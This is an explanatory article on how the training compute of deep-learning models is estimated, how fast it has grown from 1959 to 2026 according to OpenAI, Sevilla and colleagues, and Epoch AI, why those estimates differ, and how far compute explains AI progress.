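# Growth in training compute and its part in deep learning progress

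## What training compute is and how it is estimated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in the final training run of a machine-learning model. The term is used mostly in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers and underlies today's chatbots, image recognition and game-playing programs. Since about 2010, developers have increased the training compute of their largest models several-fold each year. The models have become far more capable over the same period, and many researchers consider the extra compute the main reason.

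Testing that claim requires knowing how much compute was used to train a model, but developers often don't publish the number. Many of the available figures are estimates that outsiders work out from the details developers disclose.

### How training works

A neural network uses simple arithmetic to turn input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. This is the forward pass. A program then compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the output was. In the backward pass, the program works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The update then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.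 Training repeats this cycle many thousands or millions of times, usually on a batch of examples at once. An epoch is one full run through the dataset.

In supervised learning, people supply the right answers, for example by labelling a photograph "cat". Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, needs no labels because the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, and the text contains the answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts and receives a score or reward instead of a right answer, and training adjusts it to earn more. Most RL training data therefore don't exist until the system generates them, which also takes compute.

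### Two ways to estimate

Training compute is measured in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, used in training. Chip makers use FLOP per second to describe a chip's speed. Older work often measures training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) set the pattern for most later estimates. It used two methods, which can both be illustrated with AlexNet, the image classifier whose win in a 2012 competition started the deep-learning boom.

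The first method counts operations in the network. One forward pass of AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and a factor of three covers the forward and backward passes together. The training set held 1.2 million images, and the developers went through it 90 times:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

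(The printed inputs actually multiply to 4.9 × 10^17, presumably because OpenAI rounded them for display.)

The second method starts from the hardware. AlexNet's developers trained it for five to six days on two GPUs, graphics chips that also suit neural networks, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second. No chip runs at its peak for days on end, so OpenAI assumed that these managed 33% of it:

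2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

The two answers differ by about 7%, which is closer than the method can be expected to come. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, and the largest gap among its other worked examples was between 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared both methods on a few models in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* and found that the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

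The factor of three in these estimates counts the forward pass once and adds the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation. In each layer, the backward pass calculates how the loss depends on the layer's parameters. It also calculates how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much computation as the forward pass. The 33% utilization figure is less certain, because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and how long they wait depends on the network, the hardware and the engineers' skill. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations where it can.

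### The rule for language models

For language models the count shrinks to one line. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N. The backward pass costs twice that, another 4N.

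*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the model's training compute as 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. That is about 670,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet eight years earlier.

One large exception to the rule is the mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network and only the parameters in that part count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. Epoch AI therefore estimated its pretraining compute as 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would make the estimate about 18 times too high.

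The rule also omits attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives the compute for attention as 6SdL per token, for a text of S tokens and a network of L layers and width d. A standard network has about 12Ld² parameters, so attention adds a fraction S/(12d) to the rule's total. For a width of 8,192 and texts of 8,192 tokens, that fraction is 8%. At that width, attention takes as much compute as everything else together when texts reach about 98,000 tokens.

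Small differences in how compute is counted can also change a curve fitted to the estimates. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) applied three compute formulas to the same training runs. The formulas differed in whether they counted attention and the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers). The exponent of the fitted scaling law, which predicts loss from compute, ranged from 0.065 to 0.074 depending on the formula.

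When a developer discloses neither the architecture nor the hardware, Epoch AI's last resort, as its *Estimation* explains, is to estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. These estimates assume that compute improves scores, so they can't be used to test whether it does, and Epoch AI says to exclude them from any analysis of that kind. Its database also grades every entry. A "confident" estimate should lie within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within about 31, each with 90% probability. GPT-4's estimate, which rests on secondhand reports, is graded "speculative".

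### From yearly growth to doubling time

Researchers describe the growth of training compute either as a multiple per year or as a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If compute grows by a factor g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

If training compute grows 5 times a year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln 5 = 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. Some authors prefer to give growth in orders of magnitude per year. A rate of 0.7 means that compute grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5, each year.

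A difference of a few months in doubling time leads to a large difference in compute over several years. Over five years, compute grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every 6 months, and about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, the doubling time OpenAI reported in 2018.

If training compute grows fivefold each year, an error of a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, and an error of a factor of 31 equals just over two years. Errors of that size have little effect on a trend that runs over decades, but they can easily spoil a comparison between two models from the same year.

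### What counts as compute in reinforcement learning

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, shows why RL compute is harder to count. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop. The program plays both sides of each game. Before each move, it searches many possible continuations, running its network on the positions it reaches to evaluate them and to decide which to explore further. After the game ends, an update moves the network's evaluation of each position towards the actual result, and its suggested moves towards the ones the search favoured. The improved network then plays the next games.

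DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to generate games and 64 to train the network on them. The 64 were of a newer generation, so the 78-to-1 ratio of chips doesn't give the ratio of operations. Still, an estimate that counted only the learning updates would very probably miss most of the computation.

Some published estimates count only the compute used for training updates. For DQN, an early DeepMind system that learned Atari games from the screen, OpenAI multiplied 5 million updates by 32 examples per update and by the compute needed for a forward and a backward pass on each example. This estimate leaves out the passes DQN needed to choose its moves while playing.

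When language models are trained with reinforcement learning (RL), written answers take the place of games. In DeepSeek's version, used for its reasoning model R1, the model writes a group of answers to each question and a program scores them, for instance by checking the final result of a maths problem. The update then makes answers that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely. Writing a token normally takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and the backward pass on it takes another 4, so writing requires fewer operations. It may not take less chip time, though, because chips run further below their peak speed when they generate text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15–35% of peak speed for pretraining and only 5–20% for RL, with a still lower range in their appendix. Writing takes even more compute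 on long tasks. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a model may have to generate over a million tokens on a hard task before it receives a single pass or fail.

Estimates of training compute can differ widely, and R1-Zero is the clearest example. DeepSeek made this forerunner of R1 by applying this kind of RL to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3. In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the RL took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, based on about 8,000 updates, 1,024 questions per update, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer. The numbers of questions per update and answers per question were guesses from DeepSeek's earlier work, and Epoch AI flagged them as the weakest part of the calculation.

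*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has since reported that training R1-Zero took 512 H800 GPUs about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. At the chips' full 16-bit speed, that would be 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is already below the early estimate. At Denain and Wu's 5–20% of full speed, it would be between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP. (If DeepSeek generated the answers in 8-bit arithmetic, the full-speed figure would be up to twice as high.) The early estimate was probably about ten times too high, perhaps more.

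Sources therefore differ on how much compute RL used relative to pretraining, with at least three answers for what looks like the same model. Epoch AI gave one later in 2025, based on the early estimate. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) give the others.

| Source | Included | Unit | RL relative to pretraining |
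|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | R1-Zero's RL, with a guessed batch size | FLOP | about 20% |
| *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* | R1-Zero's RL | GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | R1-Zero, R1 and the making of fine-tuning data | GPU-hours | about 5% |

If RL does use chips less fully than pretraining, the share in FLOP is lower than either of the shares in GPU-hours.

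Some developers first train a model on worked solutions written by another company's model, then add only a little RL. Microsoft did this with Phi-4-reasoning, whose RL stage Epoch AI estimated at under 10^20 FLOP. Whether to include the compute that produced those solutions in the total is a matter of convention, and an Epoch AI author found it unclear what should count as "reasoning compute". OpenAI showed its model o3 with ten times the training compute of its predecessor o1, but outsiders do not know how the company measured that compute.

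### What a figure for the final run omits

By convention, a model's training compute excludes what the developer used before the final training run on small-scale experiments, synthetic data generation, failed runs, and unreleased models. Epoch AI recommends counting pretraining but not trial runs, partly because developers seldom report them.

Counting only the final training run can leave out most of a developer's research compute. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, 12.3% of spending at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. These estimates have wide error bars. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of operations than of spending, because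 experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

A final-run figure also excludes deployment compute, which is used to answer users once the model is finished. This includes test-time compute, the extra compute a model can use on a hard question by searching or reasoning at length. A model can therefore give better answers with no change in its training compute.

Of the compute that these estimates leave out, the compute used for experiments matters most for explaining progress. Developers find better methods largely by running experiments, so some of the progress that later seems to come from better ideas also depended on compute that isn't counted in any model's total.

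### The question

OpenAI named compute, data and algorithms as three inputs to AI progress. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives the same list and focuses on compute because it is the easiest of the three to quantify. That is a sensible reason to measure compute first, but it doesn't show that compute mattered most. Epoch AI, in *Please Report Your Compute*, asks researchers to publish their compute figures so that others can tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from new algorithms.

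Compute's contribution to this progress is hard to separate from the contributions of data and algorithms. The amount of training data, D, is a factor in the formula 6ND, so doubling the training text also doubles the compute. Compute also depends on algorithms, since spreading a training run over thousands of chips took new methods. Separating the effects of compute and methods cleanly would require two hypothetical comparisons, one with today's methods on the computers of 2012 and one with the methods of 2012 on today's computers. Even then, the two effects might not add up to the total progress, because some methods help only at large scale.

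Researchers have only partial evidence of how much compute contributed to progress. The historical record can show that compute and performance rose together, but data and methods improved in the same years. An experiment that varies only the compute and holds the method fixed measures the effect of compute directly, but only for the tasks and sizes that somebody could afford to test. Statistical studies try to separate the contributions by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to perform equally well, and their results depend on the assumptions behind the comparison. The history of a single line of systems can show what its developers changed between versions, but they usually changed several things at once. AI companies may have the best evidence, because their researchers run comparisons that outsiders can't afford, but the companies choose what to publish.

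## Historical records of training runs, 1959 to 2026

A historical record of training compute lists models with their release dates and estimated training compute. Compute that grows by the same factor every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so researchers fit a line to their estimates and calculate the growth rate from its slope. The rates they find differ a lot, mostly because they include different models.

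### The first list and its extension to 1959

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez compiled the first widely cited list, of 15 systems, for OpenAI in 2018. They included systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. According to the best-fitting line, compute doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, used over 300,000 times as much compute in 2017 as AlexNet had in 2012. If compute had doubled every two years, the rule of thumb known as Moore's law, the increase would have been about sevenfold.

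OpenAI saw four periods in the data. Before 2012, few researchers trained on GPUs. From 2012 to 2014, most of the listed runs used one to eight GPUs and at most 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, the large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs and up to 10 petaflop/s-days. Larger runs brought little benefit because splitting the data over more chips had diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, researchers found ways around that limit, including much bigger batches, automated searches over many network designs, and self-play.

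A list chosen this way tracks the projects that used the most compute each year, and ordinary research may have looked quite different. OpenAI acknowledged this, noting that other important results had needed only modest compute. It left those results out of the fit.

In 2019 OpenAI added ten older systems, starting with the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. Up to 2012, compute had doubled about every two years. The old papers often omit details of the computer, so OpenAI aimed only to estimate compute to within a factor of ten. An error of that size has little effect on the trend, because doubling every two years for 53 years makes about 26 doublings, and a tenfold error at one end adds or removes only about three.

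OpenAI also remarked that the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, barely show up in the record. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the record has only ten systems over half a century, an average of one every five years, and a slump of a few years could easily fall between two of them. The list also excludes expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which attracted much of the investment at the time.

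### Three eras, 1952 to 2022

Sevilla and colleagues assembled a much longer list in 2022, with 123 "milestone" systems going back to 1952. A milestone had to learn from data, report experiments and advance the state of the art. It also needed some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical influence or use in a notable product. The team relied on its own judgement for models from 2020 onwards, because new papers hadn't had time to collect citations. The team also dropped a handful of systems that used unusually little compute for their time, often from newer areas such as poker.

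The team divided the record into three eras. In the Pre Deep Learning Era, up to 2010, compute doubled every 21 months (95% interval 17 to 29 months, from 19 systems). In the Deep Learning Era, it doubled every 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2 months, from 98 systems up to early 2022). The Large-Scale Era began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program. From then on, a few companies trained models with roughly 100 times the compute of other models. The compute of these larger models doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1 months, from 16 systems).

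The acceleration around 2010 is very clear, but it is hard to date exactly. The data show no jump at or near AlexNet in 2012, and starting the fit in that year instead of 2010 changes the doubling time by only 0.1 months. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because researchers were already training networks on GPUs and winning contests with deep networks before AlexNet.

The separate large-scale group is more doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues first looked at the plot and decided which models seemed to belong to the group, then chose a statistical threshold that would select them. A looser threshold raises the number of large-scale models since 2016 from 20 to 32 but lengthens the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the growth rate doesn't depend much on the threshold. That doesn't show that there are two groups, though, since any scatter of points has an upper edge. The team said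 it wasn't confident in the distinction.

They also fitted a separate line for each field and found that compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision and every 4.8 months in language. For games they had 13 systems, which were so scattered that the interval for the growth rate ran from shrinking compute to very fast growth.

### Larger samples, 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI has kept adding to this list. The database had over 3,700 models on 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, though many have no compute estimate. According to *Inclusion*, the rules for the database, coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, and only 215 entries date from before 2010.

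In 2024 Epoch AI refitted the trend with 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, over three times as many as before. Their training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). Epoch AI also fitted a line to frontier models alone, defined as those among the ten largest ever trained when they came out. Their compute grew faster, by a factor of 5.3 a year (4.9 to 5.7). Using the top five or top twenty instead hardly changes this growth rate.

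Growth in frontier training compute slowed to 4.2 times a year around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers had been running experiments far smaller than the available hardware allowed. They could scale up quickly until runs reached about 10^22 FLOP, and after that they needed large purpose-built clusters.

Epoch AI also checked its rates against the largest models of 2023. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 by that of Google's Gemini Ultra in December. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. The fit is good, but it doesn't show that the rate could have predicted these models, because the rate was estimated from data that include them. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to choose between a rate of 3.2 times a year for notable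 models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates give 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023.

Epoch AI's current table of notable models has 428 entries from May 2010 to September 2025. The headline growth rate is 4.4 times a year, while the underlying regression gives 4.7 (4.3 to 5.2). Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to matter here.

The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, is that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The dashboard puts the total rise in the trend among the top five models at about 10,000-fold. At that growth rate, a 10,000-fold rise takes 5.7 years, which runs from the start of 2020 to autumn 2025. The newest large models in the dashboard therefore probably date from about a year before its last update.

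| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, addendum | Well-known older systems | 1959–2012 | 1.4× | about 2 years |
| OpenAI | 15 well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems | 1952–2009 | 1.5× | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
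| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale group | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

### The largest known run

The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, which xAI released in July 2025. In a summary updated in July 2026 or later, Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a billion times as much as AlexNet. The next largest in Epoch AI's table are xAI's Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

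If the record had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. A run that size may well have happened without public knowledge, since the leading developers now rarely disclose their compute. But newer models don't always use more compute. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less than it used for GPT-4.5. Public data therefore can't show whether growth continued, slowed or sped up from late 2025 on.

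### Why the doubling times differ

The largest disagreement is between OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2012 to 2022. When they fitted their own data over OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017, they got 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2), using 31 systems instead of 15. OpenAI's figure therefore described those five years fairly well, and its small sample does not explain the disagreement.

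The difference comes from the later years, when the trend restarted at a lower level. For the 62 systems after AlphaZero, the doubling time was 4.5 months, so both halves of the record grew faster than the whole. The line for the first half ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the line for the second half starts at about 5 × 10^19, some 20 times lower. That drop makes a single line through all the data less steep. The drop is probably due to the mix of models, because the Go programs raised the end of the first line and most systems of the next few years were far smaller.

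Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or there may have been two trends all along, one for ordinary models and one for a few very expensive projects, which OpenAI's fit mixed together. On the second reading, training compute for ordinary models grew at nearly the same rate before and after AlphaZero, doubling every 4.5 months before and every 4.2 months after. They prefer this reading, partly because the single fast trend broke down so soon after OpenAI described it.

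OpenAI's trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months, broke down badly. Extrapolated from AlphaGo Zero, it gives about 9 × 10^25 FLOP by May 2020. GPT-3, which came out that month and was then the largest language model, used 3.1 × 10^23, nearly 300 times less. The analyst Alex Lyzhov compared the same two models and concluded that the doubling time had risen to more than two years. His figure was also an artefact, because he started from an extreme outlier, whereas OpenAI's trend had ended near one.

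Epoch AI measured how strongly such outliers affect the frontier trend. Growth since 2018 is 3.3 times a year if the list includes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, a closely related version, and 4.2 times a year if it excludes them. Two models out of hundreds make that difference because they were so large and came just before the slowdown.

The estimated trend also depends on whether it is fitted to all "notable" models or only the largest. In Epoch AI's table, the notable models of 2018 range from about 10^15 FLOP, for a small language model from a Belgian university and Apple, to 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP, for an image classifier from Facebook, a factor of nearly nine million. A line through all the notable models therefore partly reflects how many small academic models qualify in each period.

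The meaning of "notable" has also changed. The citation threshold in the detailed rules has risen from 1,000 to 5,000, although the database's main page, Epoch AI's *AI models*, still gives 1,000. A model can also qualify under these rules if its training cost more than $1 million. This makes sense for a database, but it means some models are listed because their training used a lot of compute, which is what the trend is supposed to measure.

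Training compute can grow very fast in a field that starts small and is catching up with others. Compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024, with the fastest growth early on. By about 2020 the largest language models were also the largest models of any kind, and after that their compute grew by a factor of about 5 a year.

The estimates differ less when the question is specific enough, but they still differ. For the largest models from 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI gets growth of 5.3 times a year with its current definition and 3.7 with its earlier one. A fit that stops in June 2020 gives 6.9, so even ten years of data don't determine the rate precisely. The highest and lowest figures for large models, OpenAI's 11.5 and the 2.3 for the large-scale group, come from shorter periods with the Go programs near the start or end.

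### AlphaGo Zero and the choice of endpoints

Estimates of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of about 230. The 300,000-fold increase reported by OpenAI implies about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, while Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10^20.

The effect on a doubling time is easy to work out. AlphaGo Zero came out 60.6 months after AlexNet, which used 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. On OpenAI's figure, compute grew by a factor of about 320,000 in that time. That is 18.3 doublings, so the doubling time is 60.6 / 18.3 = 3.3 months. On Epoch AI's figure the factor is about 1,400, or 10.4 doublings, and the doubling time is 5.8 months. Other endpoints give other answers:

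| From AlexNet to | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 3.5 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, as OpenAI counted it | October 2017 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, as Epoch AI lists it | October 2017 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 5.8 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.8 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.1 months |

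GNMT, Google's neural translation system, seems to show that growth was fast even without AlphaGo Zero, though its compute figure depends on a large guess. The hardware that OpenAI listed for GNMT comes to only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Google's production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it should have needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI multiplied by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. With that factor, OpenAI's published inputs give 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI's table has the same number, so the two are very probably the same estimate. Multiplying by 10 instead would give a doubling time from AlexNet of 4.0 months, and multiplying by 100 would give 3.1 months.

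Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't explain why the figure for AlphaGo Zero fell so far. It lists three updates to the documentation between June 2024 and July 2025, none of which mentions AlphaGo Zero or self-play. Epoch AI's current estimation rules don't mention self-play either. In 2024, Epoch AI still treated AlphaGo Zero as an outlier with exceptionally high compute, and said that most of that compute had gone into simulating games.

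Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual, told contributors to calculate training compute from GPU-hours or from "backpropagation gradient updates". For a program that learns from games it plays, the second method leaves out the compute used to play them, as OpenAI's estimate for DQN did.

The numbers in DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero fit this explanation almost perfectly. The largest version had 40 blocks of two layers, each with 256 filters, so one forward pass took about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP. Training consisted of 3.1 million updates on 2,048 board positions each. With the usual factor of three for the forward and backward passes, that gives

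3.1 million × 2,048 × 3.4 × 10^10 × 3 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP,

which is Epoch AI's figure. The program also played 29 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulated continuations per move. If a game lasted about 200 moves and each simulation needed one forward pass, the playing took

29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about twice OpenAI's figure, which is within the margin OpenAI allowed for. So the two sources very probably agree on what DeepMind did, and Epoch AI's present figure leaves out the self-play. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not something Epoch AI has stated. Its data do have a separate field for the compute used to generate synthetic training data, according to the field list in a copy on DataHub, so it may regard self-play as making data and not as training.

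If the question is how much computation it took to produce AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's figure is the right one, because it includes the computation used to generate the games the system learned from. Epoch AI's figure counts only the updates and misses more than 99% of the total. Counting only the updates does treat AlphaGo Zero like AlexNet, whose total excludes the work of photographing and labelling a million images, but people did that work rather than computers.

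This also affects anyone who uses the table to study reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft program, at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 170 times the figure it lists for AlphaGo Zero, from two years earlier. But the AlphaGo Zero figure leaves out self-play, and with that included, AlphaStar used no more compute than AlphaGo Zero.

### Garfinkel's objection

OpenAI presented its trend as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of 2018, and many readers took it as a sign that such systems were close. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2019) that the same data could equally be a sign that they were further off.

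The compute used by the largest projects doubled 18 times between 2012 and 2017. Growth at the pace of Moore's law would have produced 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase. If extra compute was the main cause of progress in those years, each doubling contributed only about a sixth as much progress as someone who had assumed Moore's law growth would have thought. Garfinkel added that such fast growth would be hard to sustain, so he expected progress to slow fairly soon, and at a disappointing level.

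He considered this the natural way to read such data. In drug research, for example, spending has grown exponentially while the rate of new discoveries has stayed about the same, and people in the industry treat this as a problem. He argued that anyone who wants to treat AI differently should give a reason.

He also named one possible reason himself. There might be a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, beyond which systems could quickly learn most of what people can do, and fast growth would bring that threshold closer. Garfinkel thought it would be very hard to make every step of that argument convincing. He also noted that OpenAI's list covered only the best-funded projects, so it matters little if progress depends on what a typical good researcher can afford.

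The reply *On AI and Compute* (2019) treated capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute is higher than expected but capability is not, the algorithms must be worse than expected, which is Garfinkel's point. But nobody can measure capability exactly, so perhaps people had underestimated capability instead. The reply conceded that Garfinkel was probably right about the default interpretation.

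It disagreed mainly about the threshold. It assumed that a brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, or roughly 10^25 over 18 years, and predicted a training run of that size within five years, even if growth slowed. GPT-4's training run passed that mark four years later, using an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The prediction about compute was good, but the comparison with a brain is questionable. One commenter objected that a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while researchers have to search for a network's design, so 18 years of brain activity would correspond to only the last part of the process, the part that needs the least compute. Another commenter pointed out that this objection applies only to some forecasts. People who extrapolate from visible progress without knowing how fast compute has been growing should predict later dates, but the objection gives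 no reason to do so to people who start from the compute they think is needed.

The first half of Garfinkel's argument holds up if compute drove the progress. If the same results took more doublings, each doubling contributed less. But yearly progress can still be very fast, even with low returns on each doubling, for as long as the doublings continue.

The largest known training run kept growing after 2020, but more slowly. It grew about 4.2 times a year from GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, so the slowdown Garfinkel expected was only partial. Progress on benchmarks did not slow. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Training compute for frontier language models has doubled about 2.3 times a year since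 2020. Each doubling is now accompanied by a gain of about 6 points instead of 2.6, so the returns have more than doubled by Garfinkel's measure.

### What the record can't show about cause

Dividing total progress by the number of doublings attributes to compute the effects of everything else that changed. The jump to 14 points a year came from a new kind of training, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and from letting models reason for longer before answering.

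The lists in this section record dates and operations, not performance. The claim that more compute made models better therefore needs other evidence, and OpenAI simply stated in a 2018 post that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" in many areas. Research budgets, the number of researchers, data and methods also grew over the same years, and almost any two quantities that rise steadily for a decade will correlate.

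Progress in deep learning may also have caused the growth in training compute. Companies seem to spend more on training after they see good results. In Epoch AI's own account of the years before 2018, developers bought bigger clusters after they realised that deep learning worked at larger scale. If better methods had produced all of the early successes, and those successes had attracted the money, the curve of training compute could look much the same. The change of pace around 2010 doesn't show which caused which, because it was gradual and the new methods spread at the same time as the use of GPUs.

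If performance in some field had improved a great deal while its training compute stood still, compute could not have been the main reason for the improvement. Language models improved enormously between late 2017 and 2020, but their training compute also grew. The original Transformer, the network design that nearly all later language models use, took 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP in June 2017, and GPT-3 took about 42,000 times as much three years later. The largest run of any kind only about doubled between October 2017 and GPT-3, on OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, because language models had started far below the record. When models are compared within a field, this period is therefore consistent with compute being the main reason for progress.

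The same example shows that a model's compute can be a poor measure of its importance. The Transformer used about 1/900 of the compute Epoch AI lists for GNMT, a translation model from a year earlier, yet it changed the field far more. Finding out what the Transformer's design could do then took enormous amounts of compute, and we can't tell from the record how to divide the credit between the design and the compute.

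Compute figures have also become harder to compare. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, puts pretraining at 90–99% of total training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Since then, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning and generating training data with other models. Two models with the same pretraining compute can now differ widely in ability, and a list that covers only some of these stages will omit part of the reason.

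The most serious gap in these records is that they tend to omit failed runs. A model is usually listed because it set a record, was widely cited or attracted users. When a company spends heavily on a run and the result disappoints, it often publishes nothing. In a database of successful models, large runs would therefore be associated with good results even if half of all large runs had failed.

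## Where the extra compute came from and how long its growth can last

A developer can put more compute into a training run by using more chips, running them for longer or using faster chips. Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown since 2018 among models that were among the ten largest when released. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor, then repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the growth rates could vary.

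| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The factors multiply, so together they give 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 = 3.65 times a year. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, which makes it possible to divide the growth into shares. For the number of chips, the share is

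ln 1.69 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) = 0.525 / 1.294 ≈ 41%.

(The shares in the table add up to 101% because of rounding.)

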